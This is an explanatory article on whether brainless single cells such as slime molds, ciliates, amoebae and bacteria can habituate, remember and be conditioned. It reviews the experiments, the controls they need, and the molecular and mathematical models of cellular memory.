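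Quanta Magazine also reported that slime molds remember after a year of dormancy, based on results Dussutour had presented at a meeting. Boussard and colleagues mention the year-long test but left it out of their analysis because 224 of 267 control samples died, compared with about half of the 288 trained ones. The neuroscientist John Smythies objected, telling Quanta that learning implies behavior and that dying is not behavior. His objection to the survival figures is fair, since a cell already loaded with salt may withstand a salty environment better. The objection doesn't apply to the one-month test, in which the researchers measured how living plasmodia moved.

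### A memory or a chemical side effect

Smith-Ferguson, Burnham and Beekman (2021), in *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism*, repeatedly exposed plasmodia to light, salt or lavender in a setup where taking a risk led to better food. Reid reports that the plasmodia exposed to salt became more likely to avoid it. This looks like sensitization, the opposite of what the French group found.

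Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suggest that their plasmodia accumulated more salt than the earlier ones, which were exposed for a long time but only once. If so, stored salt must reduce avoidance at moderate levels and increase it at high ones, which is plausible because salt is harmless in small amounts and damaging in large ones. However, Boussard and colleagues only saw avoidance fall as sodium rose, so the reversal at high levels remains a conjecture until someone measures sodium and behavior across a wider range.

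Another problem is that Boussard and colleagues trained their plasmodia with a single long stimulus, by keeping them on salty food for six days. Smart and colleagues call a declining response to a lasting stimulus "adaptation". Boussard's team verified that this method has about the same effect as the older one with separate exposures, but the two methods could still work through different processes.

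The stored salt meets the definition of memory used here, but that definition is broad, and the salt may not be a memory in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a person who drank a liter of water an hour ago will walk past a fountain without drinking. The water in their body is a trace of the earlier drinking and changes what they do, but few people would call it a memory of drinking.

Salt in a slime mold may work in a similar way. Boussard and colleagues note that sodium outside the cell slows the slime mold down by altering the voltage across its membrane, and they suggest that sodium entering the cell could restore that voltage. In that case, salt affects the trained plasmodium less because the difference between inside and outside is smaller, not because the plasmodium has learned to disregard it. An experimenter could test this by loading cells with another substance that shifts the voltage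 or the water balance in the same way. If those cells also crossed salt readily, tolerance would be the better description. If only sodium worked, the case for a specific record of salt would be stronger.

The argument from tolerance is less persuasive for quinine and caffeine. The French experiments used them at concentrations 25 to 100 times lower than that of the salt in the test bridges, too low to upset the cell's water balance much. Boussard and colleagues think plasmodia might absorb and store these substances too, as some plants do, but they measured only sodium.

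Yoneoka and Takamatsu provide the best evidence that quinine habituation involves more than a stored chemical. They photographed the network of tubes that each plasmodium formed on the food after crossing. Controls usually formed a branching tree, while plasmodia trained with quinine began with a tree and changed to a mesh over three or four days. On the fifth day, the researchers cut the network of some trained plasmodia in a Y shape and let the wounds heal before the test. They left others uncut but turned them by 90 or 180 degrees before placing them at the bridge. The cut plasmodia and the turned ones covered less of the quinine bridge, and crossed it more slowly, than trained plasmodia that had been neither cut nor turned.

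Cutting or turning a plasmodium shouldn't remove quinine from it. Yoneoka and Takamatsu reason that if the memory were only stored quinine, the treated plasmodia should have crossed quinine bridges as readily as before. Injury is a poor explanation for the change, since the same cuts made little difference on plain bridges and the turned plasmodia had no cuts. However, turning brings a different part of the cell to the front, and the researchers did not measure whether quinine was spread evenly through the cell.

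It is unclear how a mesh would help. Plasmodia with mesh networks pulse faster, and the researchers suspected that faster pulsing pumps the cell across the bridge. However, they found no direct correlation between pulse rate and crossing. On plain bridges, network shape did not affect area or speed. The mesh may also be partly a by-product of training, since it tended to form when a plasmodium had abandoned the bitter bridge entirely and lost its connection with the starting block, which happened more often as the days went by.

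A stored substance probably accounts for much of the effect with salt, and "tolerance" may describe it as well as "memory" does. With quinine, the arrangement of the cell also seems to matter. Whether either effect counts as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. In Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Fred Keijzer compares the question to the debate over whether Pluto is a planet, and says he sees no clear scientific reason to deny that organisms without neurons can learn.

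### The slime trail as a map

In 2012 Reid, Tanya Latty, Audrey Dussutour and Madeleine Beekman tested whether a plasmodium finds its way better by avoiding its own slime trail. They put plasmodia in a dish with sugar on the far side of a U-shaped barrier. A plasmodium that only followed the sugar would crawl into the U and stay there. To escape, a plasmodium had to move away from the sugar for a while.

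For some plasmodia, the team first coated the whole dish with slime so that a new trail could not stand out. These cells reached the sugar much less efficiently. Reid reports that a usable trail wasn't necessary in simple surroundings without a trap. The comparison is convincing because coating the dish removed only the information in the trail and left the cell, the food and the barrier unchanged. Dussutour, quoted in The Scientist's *Slime Mold Smarty Pants*, explains that the easiest way for a single cell to remember where it has been is to leave something there.

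The trail is an odd kind of memory because it records that a slime mold has passed, but not which one. Plasmodia also respond to slime from genetically identical neighbors, avoiding it if the neighbor was starved or stressed and moving toward it if the neighbor was well fed. A strong enough food signal can override the avoidance. Reid, Beekman and colleagues, in *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, compare this behavior to that of animals that avoid patches they have already exploited. Biologists usually attribute the animals' behavior to sophisticated nervous systems, whereas much of the slime mold's behavior can be explained by a single rule for responding to slime.

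Avoiding its own slime does not always help a plasmodium. In 2017 Jules Smith-Ferguson and three coworkers compared plasmodia with and without a usable trail in three kinds of maze. The trail helped in open mazes with scattered obstacles and in simple labyrinths with three paths and two decision points. It did not help in harder labyrinths, which had three decision points and several long dead ends. A plasmodium that took a wrong turn there had covered the only way out with slime, and its aversion to the slime kept it from quickly going back. An animal that remembered the layout could have turned back, but the trail shows only where the plasmodium has been, not whether that route led anywhere.

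### Anticipating cold, dry spells

Cold, dry air makes a plasmodium slow down. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa, Atsushi Tero, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and Yoshiki Kuramoto exposed plasmodia to short spells of it at regular intervals, such as once an hour. They stopped after three spells, but the plasmodia still slowed down at about the time the fourth was due.

When no more spells came, the plasmodia went back to moving steadily. Up to six hours later, the researchers gave them one more spell, after which the plasmodia again slowed down at the old interval. *Acting without Central Agent* cites the experiment as evidence of learning and memory in single cells. Rajan and colleagues found no such anticipation in *Stentor*.

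The simplest explanation of this doesn't require the cell to record individual spells. Suppose the cell contains many slow chemical rhythms with different periods, normally out of step. Hourly spells would bring the rhythms with periods near an hour into step, and together they would slow the cell at the next hour. Without further spells, they would drift out of step and the slowing would disappear, but the rhythms would still be running, so a single new spell could bring them back into step. Reid says that *Physarum* may time intervals with its own oscillations, as rats appear to do, but nobody has tested this. Engineers have built a simple electronic circuit that imitates the effect.

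On this account the cell retains information, because its later behavior depends on the interval between past cold spells. Saying that it "expects" the cold also makes a claim about what the slowing means to the cell, and the experiment cannot support that claim.

### Food recorded in the width of tubes

A slime mold can also keep a record in its network of tubes. When part of the network touches food, that part releases a substance that softens the tube walls. The flow inside the tubes carries the substance along, and the substance helps to drive that flow because softer walls contract further. Researchers have not identified the substance, though the main candidates are calcium ions and ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Mirna Kramar and Karen Alim reported in 2021 that tubes near a food source grow thicker, while tubes far away or pointing in the wrong direction shrink.

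The difference in width could remain as a record of where the food was. A basic law of fluid flow explains why it would matter later. How easily a tube carries fluid, its conductance κ, is

κ = πa⁴ / 8μl

where a is the tube's radius, l its length and μ the thickness, or viscosity, of the fluid. Because the radius enters to the fourth power, a tube twice as wide carries 16 times as much fluid under the same pressure. When the plasmodium later meets food in the same direction, the wide tubes can deliver the softening substance and the body's mass there faster. On this view the network "reads out" its memory by letting fluid flow through it, with no separate step of retrieval. Reid suggests that the shrinking of other tubes could count as forgetting.

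Reid notes that this mechanism is limited because a softening substance could account for attraction to food but not for avoidance, in which the cell stiffens. *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), which Alim co-authored, adds another limit. The researchers confined 32 plasmodia in dark patches shaped like hexagons, squares, triangles, diamonds and stars, surrounded by blue light, which slime molds strongly avoid. There was no food. The plasmodia pushed small extensions out in many directions before leaving, nearly always along the longest axis of the shape.

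In a hexagonal trap that the team analyzed in detail, this took about an hour and a half. The main direction of the contraction waves kept changing until about 20 minutes before the escape, when it settled, and the plasmodium left in that direction. To see why, Schick and colleagues calculated how much of the energy in each contraction pattern carries fluid forward and how much sloshes it back and forth. The layout of the whole network determined which patterns moved fluid most efficiently. A single gap in the hexagonal network was enough to change the most efficient direction.

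They conclude that "local softening alone cannot account for the observed escape behavior." Their plasmodia were untrained, so the experiment doesn't test whether tube width stores the location of food. But the result means a thick tube alone cannot determine where the cell goes next, because the rest of the network also shapes the flow. This also helps make sense of the Tokyo results. If one gap can redirect a plasmodium, cutting or turning a trained network could well change how the cell crosses a bridge, whatever chemicals it contains.

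### Why solving a maze is not learning

The best-known slime mold experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2000. Nakagaki and two colleagues filled every corridor of a small maze with plasmodia and put food at two points. Over the following hours, the plasmodia withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, leaving a single tube along the shortest path between the food sources. The team wrote of "a primitive intelligence", and the result is often cited alongside experiments on memory.

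A rat shows that it has learned a maze by making fewer mistakes on later attempts. Nakagaki's plasmodia had only one attempt, and they never had to choose a route, since they occupied all four from the start. The food at both ends drove fluid back and forth between them. The shortest connection carried the most fluid, so it thickened while the others shrank. The final tube does depend on what happened earlier, but so does the shape of a riverbed. As Reid points out, researchers have always presented these mazes as tests of navigation and never made a plasmodium solve the same maze twice.

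A plasmodium can solve some mazes without memory. In 2012 Andrew Adamatzky placed food at the center of a circular labyrinth cut into agar and a plasmodium at the outside. The food's scent could spread only along the corridors, so it was strongest along the shortest route, and the plasmodium only had to follow it. A plasmodium choosing between good food in bright light and poorer food in the dark is also responding to present conditions, and needs no memory of earlier ones.

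Reid and Beekman's 2013 experiment comes closer to a test of learning. They used a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 possible routes. On the first attempt, plasmodia sometimes found a shortest path but often built a longer one. The researchers then altered the maze. Many plasmodia withdrew completely and flowed back in, and this time they always built a shortest path. Their earlier visit may have helped, but perhaps only because, as Reid suggests, their own slime kept them out of places they had already explored. To show that a plasmodium had learned the maze, an experimenter would have to give it the same maze again on clean agar, with the food in the same place, and compare it with plasmodia that had never been in the maze.

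## Conditioning experiments on single cells

In his 2023 review, Reid judges that no one has convincingly shown associative learning in *Physarum*. Plasmodia in the French bridge experiments could in principle have learned to associate quinine with food, because they found food after crossing a bitter bridge. Testing this would require a control group exposed to quinine just as often without reaching food. Habituation is still the better explanation, because trained plasmodia avoided quinine again after two days on plain bridges, even though they had not encountered quinine without food during that time. However, they may have forgotten the association.

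Researchers have claimed that ciliates and amoebae can be conditioned. These claims are bolder than those about habituation, and more contested. Neuroscientists usually explain Pavlovian conditioning by changes in synapses, the junctions between neurons. A single-celled organism has no synapses, so if it can learn that one event predicts another, it must store the link in some other way, and neurons might be able to do the same. Some researchers treat certain forms of associative learning as a mark of consciousness.

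The dispute began with the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the movements of simple organisms as tropisms, direct reactions to stimuli such as light, gravity or an electric current. Jennings, his contemporary, thought that a cell could transfer its response from one stimulus to another, much as Pavlov's dogs did, but he had little evidence. Later experimenters tried to find that evidence, and their critics usually looked for simpler explanations of the results.

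### What the controls have to rule out

In a conditioning experiment, the experimenter has to show that the organism responds to the signal because of what it predicts.

Suppose that 20 percent of the *Stentor* cells in an experiment contract at a weak tap before training. The experimenter then follows each weak tap with a strong one, and after a number of these pairs, 45 percent contract at the weak tap. A second group gets the same number of weak and strong taps, but at unrelated times, and its response rises from 20 to 40 percent. Pairing is therefore unnecessary for 20 points of the first group's 25-point increase, which probably come from sensitization. Only the other 5 points can be credited to association, and with 100 cells in each group even those are doubtful, because the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The experimenter would need nearly 800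 cells per group for 5 points to equal two standard errors.

The timing of the unpaired taps matters too. If the experimenter always keeps the two kinds apart, a weak tap becomes a sign that no strong tap is coming, and a cell that can learn might respond less to it. That would exaggerate the effect of pairing. The psychologist Robert Rescorla's "truly random control" avoids this by making the two stimuli independent of each other. The quantity that matters is

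ΔP = P(strong tap | weak tap) − P(strong tap | no weak tap)

If a strong tap follows 80 percent of weak taps but also comes in 80 percent of the intervals without a weak tap, ΔP is zero. The two taps have occurred together many times, but the weak tap does not help predict the strong one, and animals trained this way do not become conditioned.

Experimenters can also reverse the order, giving the strong tap before the weak one. The taps are just as close together, but the weak one no longer predicts the strong one. If cells respond as much after reversed pairs as after forward ones, sensitization is the more likely cause. Groups that get only weak taps or only strong taps show how much the response changes through repetition or strong taps alone. Whoever scores the videos should not know which group a cell belongs to, because some cells contract halfway or wander, and expectations can influence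 how the scorer counts them.

### Gelber's wire

Beatrice Gelber started training *Paramecium aurelia* while she was a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University. In the first experiment of her 1952 paper, she dipped a wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time. On every third dip during training, she coated the wire with bacteria as food. Afterwards she dipped the wire without bacteria and counted the cells that clung to it. More cells clung than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Gershman and colleagues reassessed her work in 2021 in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*.

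Repeated exposure to the wire alone might have produced this increase, so in a second experiment she gave one group only dips of a clean wire. That group's response did not rise. This control tested the effect of the wire alone, but neither experiment included a group that received the bacteria and the wire at separate times.

Gelber continued the work at the University of Chicago. She reported in 1956 that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, and in 1958 that they still responded three hours after training if she had spaced out the training, but not if she had packed it together. Bees and people also remember better after spaced practice. In later experiments the effect lasted up to 12 hours, and it sometimes grew before it faded. Gelber thought the memory might lie in the cell's large nucleus. *Paramecium* reorganizes its nuclear material when it mates or fertilizes itself,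 so she used a single mating type and fed the cells sparingly to prevent both.

The psychologist Donald Jensen, who also worked with paramecia, objected in 1957 that bacteria might make the cells more likely to cling to any surface, perhaps because bacteria give off carbon dioxide. He showed that adding bacteria to a culture made more paramecia attach to the bottom of the slide. However, he did not use a wire, and Gelber could not reproduce his result.

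His other objection was that the wire had left food behind. When he sampled the fluid after training, he found large numbers of bacteria near the wire and few farther away. The paramecia might have been gathering there to feed, without remembering the wire. Gelber answered that she had routinely stirred the slide between trials, and Jensen replied that her stirring was too gentle to scatter the bacteria. She also pointed out that he had used concentrations of bacteria several orders of magnitude higher than hers, and had put them in distilled water instead of culture fluid. She remarked that a steak left in an empty room lasts longer than one left with a hungry dog. Jensen thought an earthworm blundering through soil was a better comparison than a dog. Another psychologist, Kellogg, responded that earthworms can learn.

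In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's training and got the same effect. But when they stirred the culture vigorously and tested the cells again, the response to the wire had disappeared. They concluded that leftover bacteria had been attracting the cells.

Gershman and colleagues argue instead that stirring spread the food through the dish, so the wire no longer predicted it, and animals stop responding to a signal under such conditions. They apply the same reasoning to Jensen's high concentrations, which would have left food around whether or not the wire was present. This could explain the stirring result, but only if the paramecia unlearned the link between wire and food in the short time between stirring and test. Leftover bacteria explain the result more directly. An older objection seems stronger. In 1966 the psychologist James McConnell doubted that even a well-trained rat would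 run its maze right after being shaken, and he complained that Katz and Deterline had not controlled for the effects of vigorous stirring itself.

Some of Gelber's own results count against the explanation that leftover bacteria attracted the cells. Her cells did not respond to the wire in the dark, although bacteria should release as much scent in the dark as in the light. Trained cells also responded more to food on the wire than to food alone. Neither finding is decisive. Light may affect how paramecia swim in general, and moving the trained cells into fresh fluid with an unused wire would have been a simpler test.

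Gershman and colleagues conclude that, whatever their limitations, Gelber's experiments "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning in Paramecia." That goes further than the evidence. The effect seems real, because her critics found it too, but neither side isolated its cause. Most later reviews dismissed her work or didn't mention it. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn*, Gershman says the idea of learning in unicellular creatures "still doesn't go down well" among some *Paramecium* biologists.

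### Tubes, light, vibration, shock and heat

Other experimenters tried to train ciliates before and after Gelber. In 1911 Day and Bentley put paramecia into a tube so narrow that the cells had trouble turning around, and the cells reversed direction faster with practice. In 1940 French used a wider tube and found that paramecia got better at escaping by swimming downward. Some researchers interpreted this improvement as associative learning, assuming that touching the walls is unpleasant for the cell and that the cell connects certain movements with relief.

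Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* reports that *Stentor* also escapes faster with experience, but only from a vertical tube. Hinkle and Wood found a likely reason in 1994. The longer their *Stentor* spent in the tube, the more often they swam downward, even when the exit was at the top. Cells that had learned where the exit was should have swum up instead.

Experiments with shock and heat have a similarly mixed record. Bramstedt in 1935 and Soest in 1937 reported training ciliates with these stimuli, but in 1939 Grabowski argued that changes in the chemistry of the water could explain the apparent learning. The bacteria around Gelber's wire pose much the same problem. Further attempts by Best and by Mirsky and Katz in the 1950s did not settle the matter.

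In the best-controlled experiment of this group, Hennessey and colleagues (1979) paired a vibration with an electric shock, and their paramecia began to avoid the vibration. The avoidance lasted up to 24 hours. It did not develop under Rescorla's random control, which used the same two stimuli with no relation between them. Sensitization should have appeared in both groups, so the difference between them is better evidence of association than anything in Gelber's first paper.

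In 2006, Armus and colleagues trained paramecia with an attraction instead of a punishment. Paramecia tend to swim toward the cathode, the negative electrode, and the team used light to mark where the current would draw them. The cells learned to associate the light with the cathode. Still, Gershman and colleagues call the evidence from all these studies equivocal. Even the successful experiments often did not vary the training systematically or test any explanation of how the cell might store what it learned.

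### Amoebae that crawl to the wrong electrode

*Amoeba proteus* moves toward the cathode in a strong electric field. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, tried to reverse this with nFMLP, a peptide that bacteria release and that amoebae may detect as a sign of prey. They kept the cells in a small glass chamber and passed the current through agar bridges to keep the electrodes out of the cells' medium. All 50 untrained amoebae went to the cathode. With the peptide on one side and no current, 86 percent of another 50 went toward the peptide.

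Training was a single half-hour session with the current on and the peptide at the anode, the positive electrode, so the two stimuli drew the amoebae in opposite directions. Of 180 amoebae, 53 percent crawled to the anode. The team rested 85 of these for five minutes in clean medium, then moved them to a chamber that had never held peptide. With only the current on, 82 percent went to the anode again.

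The clean chamber deals with the main complaint against Gelber. An amoeba might have carried some peptide with it, but that would not have steered it in any particular direction. The team also swapped the electrodes and tested 50 amoebae that had already been through this procedure, and 58 percent crawled to the anode in its new position. After a longer rest, 14 of another 25 did the same. The amoebae were therefore following the field rather than a fixed direction in the chamber. The habit lasted between 20 and 95 minutes, with an average of 44 minutes among the cells that the team saw lose it.

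The same group then repeated the experiment with three species, *Amoeba proteus*, *Metamoeba leningradensis* and *Amoeba borokensis*. In *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) tracked more than 2,000 cells. Of 458 cells that were exposed to the current and the peptide together, 55 percent went to the anode. The team retested 217 of these with the current alone, and 78 percent returned to the anode, with little difference between the species.

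The controls from both studies show what it takes to produce the reversal.

| Earlier treatment | Cells retested | Response to current alone |
|---|---|---|
| Current and peptide together, peptide at the anode; cell went to the anode | 85 *A. proteus* (2019) | 82 percent to the anode |
| The same, but the cell went to the cathode | 25 *A. proteus* (2019) | All to the cathode |
| Peptide without current | 50 *A. proteus* (2019) | All to the cathode |
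| Peptide without current | 50 *M. leningradensis* (2021) | 90 percent to the cathode |
| Current without peptide | 58 *M. leningradensis* (2021) | Practically all to the cathode |
| Current and peptide together, peptide at the cathode | 55 *A. proteus* (2021) | 98 percent to the cathode |

In their first paper, De la Fuente and colleagues wrote that they could not claim classical Pavlovian conditioning in the strict sense because they had not yet run the complete controls. They also offered another explanation, that exposure to the peptide makes some cells crawl toward the anode without any association. The last control in the table counts against this explanation. Those amoebae received the peptide and the current at the same time, as the trained ones did, and none turned clearly toward the anode afterwards.

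The team may also have selected unusual cells instead of training ordinary ones, since it retested only those that had gone to the anode. Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues did find populations that ignored the current or went to the anode without training, and they ran a five-minute check before each experiment that used the field. But about 96 percent of untrained cells went to the cathode. Even if the other 4 percent all preferred the anode, they would make up only about 18 of the 458 cells, and about 170 returned to the anode in the retest.

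The controls do not show whether the amoebae learned about food or were changed by the crawling itself. Every amoeba that later chose the anode had already spent half an hour moving toward it. Those that were exposed to the same field and peptide but moved to the cathode kept going to the cathode. The learning explanation is that only the first group found that the anode led to the peptide, which signals food. But half an hour of crawling against the usual direction might reverse a cell's response to the field, whatever drew it that way. An experimenter could check by driving amoebae to the anode with something other than food, such as light if they avoid it. If they also went back to the anode afterwards, their return would not depend on a memory of the peptide.

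The procedure also differs from textbook conditioning. The current was not a neutral signal, since untrained amoebae respond to it strongly, and the cells had one long session instead of a series of pairings. Both stimuli were on at the same time, so neither could serve as a cue that the other was coming.

Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues tracked the cells by hand, and their methods do not mention blind scoring. This hardly matters for an amoeba that crawls several millimeters straight to one side, but it matters more for doubtful cases, because the 2019 criterion also counted a cell that set off toward the cathode and then corrected its course. The second study adds species and better controls, but largely the same team ran it, so it is not an independent replication.

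### Paired taps in Stentor

In 2026 Samuel Gershman's group at Harvard reported associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*, a species whose habituation it had already measured in detail. The group posted the work on the preprint server bioRxiv, and Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* described it as not yet peer-reviewed. Gershman told Refractor he was surprised because there was no earlier evidence of associative learning in this organism and the evidence from other single cells was controversial.

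The team tapped the dishes from below, as in its habituation study, this time with a few dozen cells in each. In the pairing experiment, it gave a weak tap, which makes relatively few cells contract, and then a strong tap one second later. It repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a contracted cell needs to stretch out again. The share of cells contracting at the weak tap rose at first and then fell.

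Press accounts differ on when the response began to fall. According to a Russian news report, Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, the response rose and fell within ten pairs, whereas Refractor reports that it fell after the first ten. In the Rambler report, Gershman says that the response does not rise and fall this way when the cells get only the weak tap.

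That comparison shows that the strong tap matters, but not that the cell connects the two taps. Sensitization, which *Stentor* also shows, could combine with habituation to produce a rise and a fall. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 percent of cells initially contract at the weak tap. Sensitization from the strong taps adds a total of 12 points after one pair, 18 after two and 20 from the third pair on, while habituation subtracts 2 points for each pair. Whichever tap comes first in each pair, the response climbs to 34 percent after the second pair, stays there after the third and is back at 20 percent after the tenth.

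Association could also produce the bump. As the cells habituated to the strong tap, the weak tap would predict something that no longer disturbed them, and they would stop contracting at it. An experimenter needs two control groups to tell the explanations apart, one that gets the same taps unpaired and one that gets them in reverse order. Neither press account mentions such groups.

Unpaired controls would be awkward to run with *Stentor*. If a weak tap comes soon after a strong one, most of the cells are still curled up and cannot contract again. The experimenter would have to slow the schedule for both paired and unpaired cells, or measure the response in separate trials with a weak tap alone, after the cells had stretched out. A slower schedule would also allow the experimenter to vary the gap between the taps. An association should depend on how closely the strong tap follows the weak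 one, while sensitization should depend mainly on how recent and frequent the strong taps are.

Shashank Shekhar, a biophysicist at Emory University who has studied how *Stentor* cells gather in groups to feed, told Rambler his intuition was that if one single-celled organism can do this, others can too. Gershman suspects that the memory involves the touch receptors that let calcium into the cell. Repeated taps might modify some of these receptors so that they act as a switch and stop the contraction. This would explain the fall in the response more easily than the rise, which is the part that suggests association.

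## Molecular and mathematical studies of cellular memory

Counting contractions cannot show whether taps modify the touch receptors of *Stentor*, as Gershman proposes, because many different molecular changes would produce the same counts. In *Escherichia coli*, by contrast, biologists know how the cell records recent conditions, which proteins write and erase the record, and how the record changes the cell's swimming. The record lasts only seconds, but no other cell's memory has such a complete explanation.

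### How a bacterium compares now with a few seconds ago

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly moved *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform solution into another that contained more of an attractant. Neither solution had a gradient, yet the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming toward the attractant, so they must have been responding to the change in concentration over time.

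In *E. coli*, the signal passes from the outside of the cell to the flagella in five steps:

1. Receptors in the membrane bind sugars or amino acids outside the cell. On the inside they hold an enzyme, CheA.
2. An empty receptor keeps CheA active. Active CheA takes a phosphate group from ATP and passes it to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with its phosphate drifts to the motors of the flagella and makes them more likely to turn clockwise.
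4. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and the cell runs, usually for about a second. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then runs in a new direction.
5. Another protein, CheZ, strips the phosphate from CheY within a fraction of a second, so the motors follow the current state of the receptors.

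An attractant makes CheA less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the cell tumbles less often, and runs toward the attractant last longer than runs away from it. Repellents have the opposite effect.

With these steps alone, a cell in a sweet solution would hardly tumble again and could not steer. A slower process corrects this. One enzyme, CheR, attaches methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. Each receptor has about four main sites for them. A methylated receptor activates CheA more strongly, which offsets the attractant. CheR works mostly on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones, so methyl groups build up when activity is low and disappear when it is high. A simple rule captures the result:

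dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Here m is the average number of methyl groups per receptor, t is time, and a is the activity of the receptors and their CheA, from 0 (all off) to 1 (all on). The set point a₀ is the activity at which the cell adds and removes methyl groups equally fast, and k sets the speed of the correction.

Suppose a₀ is 0.3 and, near this point, a = 0.5m − s, where s is the damping effect of the sugar. In weak sugar s is 0.2, so a cell with m = 1 has an activity of 0.3 and m stays constant. Stronger sugar then raises s to 0.4. Activity drops at once to 0.1 and the cell almost stops tumbling. Because a is now below a₀, m rises and increases the activity. If k is 0.2 per second, the activity recovers 63 percent of the drop in ten seconds. Both stop rising when m reaches 1.4, since 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.4 is again 0.3.

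The rule has no term for the amount of sugar, and the methylation level can stop changing only when a equals a₀, so activity ends up at the same value at any constant sugar level. Engineers call this integral feedback, because m adds up the past differences between a₀ and a. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues altered the amounts of the proteins in living cells. This changed the cells' usual tumbling rate and how long they took to adapt, but they still returned precisely to their rate before the stimulus. The rule predicts this, because exact adaptation doesn't depend on particular values of k or a₀. The rule fails once the methylation sites are full, and adaptation to high concentrations of the amino acid serine is incomplete.

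The comparison works because binding follows the present concentration almost immediately, while methylation still reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured the effect in 1986 by giving *E. coli* brief pulses of attractant. The motors became more likely to turn counterclockwise for about a second, then less likely than usual for about three seconds, and the two changes canceled out. In effect, the cell takes the average concentration over the last second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. The run continues for longer if these averages are 11 and 10 units, but the cell tumbles at its usual rate if both are 100. A much longer memory would help little with steering, because collisions with water molecules turn a swimming cell by roughly 90 degrees in ten seconds.

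After adapting, a cell in concentrated sugar and a cell in plain water tumble equally often, but the cell in sugar carries more methyl groups. If it is moved into plain water, it tumbles far more than the other cell until it loses the extra groups. Two cells can therefore behave identically and still differ in what they have retained, as the phase portraits suggest for rested *Stentor*.

### Drugs, calcium and inheritance in Stentor

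Researchers are still looking for the molecular changes that store memory in *Stentor*, as methyl groups do in bacteria. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) interfered with several candidate processes and measured how habituation changed.

| What the team did | Result |
|---|---|
| Blocked protein synthesis with cycloheximide or puromycin | Faster habituation, and the cells stayed habituated longer |
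| Used RNA interference to reduce one calcium-binding protein | Faster habituation |
| Added calcium to the cells' surroundings | Better habituation |
| Inhibited kinases or phosphatases, the enzymes that add and remove phosphate | Worse habituation |
| Gave KN-93, which inhibits the kinase CaMKII and also blocks some calcium channels | Slower and weaker habituation |
| Followed habituated cells through division | Daughter cells could keep the memory |

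The result of blocking protein synthesis was unexpected, because the same treatment usually prevents animals from forming long-term memories. Wallace Marshall, the senior researcher, told his university, UCSF, that biologists have long thought that "forming a memory meant making a molecule, and forgetting meant losing it."

An earlier model, from Rajan and Marshall (2024) in *Cellular cognition*, helps to explain why *Stentor* might do the reverse. In the model, taps inactivate or destroy touch receptors, and the response recovers as the cell makes new ones. If each tap disables 10 percent of the working receptors and the cell replaces 2 percent of the full set in the minute between taps, about 48 percent of the receptors work after ten taps. Without replacement, only 35 percent do, and the number does not recover when the taps stop. Like the drugged cells, a cell without replacement habituates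 faster and forgets more slowly. The model also includes a voltage threshold for contraction, so a gradual loss of receptors can end in a sudden loss of the response, which fits the abrupt switching of individual cells.

Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* offers another explanation, that blocking protein synthesis might free energy and molecules for storing the memory. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the memory should last longer. A more serious worry is that the drugs weaken cells, which might make them contract less. If a drugged cell ignored the usual tap but contracted at a harder one, that would be evidence against weakening.

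The surveys of proteins and gene activity are weaker evidence. Rajan and colleagues looked for molecules whose amounts changed as cells habituated and recovered, and found calcium-binding proteins, phosphatases and relatives of CaMKII. But tapping also makes a cell contract and interrupts its feeding, and either could change its proteins for reasons unrelated to memory. They called the surveys exploratory and used them to choose later experiments. The evidence is stronger for one of the calcium-binding proteins, because reducing it changed habituation.

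The evidence for CaMKII's role is suggestive. In neurons, this enzyme can add phosphate to itself and stay active after the calcium that activated it is gone, so it is a natural candidate for storing information. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* also mentions a CaMKII-dependent timer as a possible way for a cell to measure intervals. But KN-93 blocks calcium channels as well as CaMKII, so it could weaken habituation by keeping calcium out, even if CaMKII plays no role. Calcium's role is not simple either, since adding calcium and removing a calcium-binding protein both helped habituation. UCSF describes it as established that *Stentor* stores memories by modifying proteins it already has. The experiments make this likely, but a direct demonstration would require finding the phosphate on the touch receptors.

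The memory survives cell division, which fits a change spread over the whole surface. If 60 percent of a parent cell's receptors are inactive and its surface is divided evenly, 60 percent should be inactive in each daughter. The daughters then start life habituated to taps they never received. They inherit the parent's altered molecules without any change in the genes, and the habituation should fade as they replace the receptors.

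### The leaky integrator

Most mathematical models of habituation start from the equation for a leaky integrator:

dx/dt = u − x/T

Here x is the size of the memory trace, u is the input from the stimulus, and T is the time constant, which sets how slowly the trace decays. When the input stops, u is zero and the solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−t/T). If T is one hour, 37 percent of the trace remains after one hour, 14 percent after two, 5 percent after three and under 1 percent after five. The methylation rule lacks the leak term, −x/T, and exactly cancels the effect of a constant stimulus.

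Habituation requires the trace to suppress the response. In *Stentor*, x might be the amount of inactivated receptor. Repeated taps raise x and weaken the response until each tap adds only as much x as is lost before the next, at which point the response levels off. When the taps stop, x falls and the response recovers. A single stored quantity therefore accounts for both the decline and the recovery, the two features that Smart and colleagues treat as necessary for habituation.

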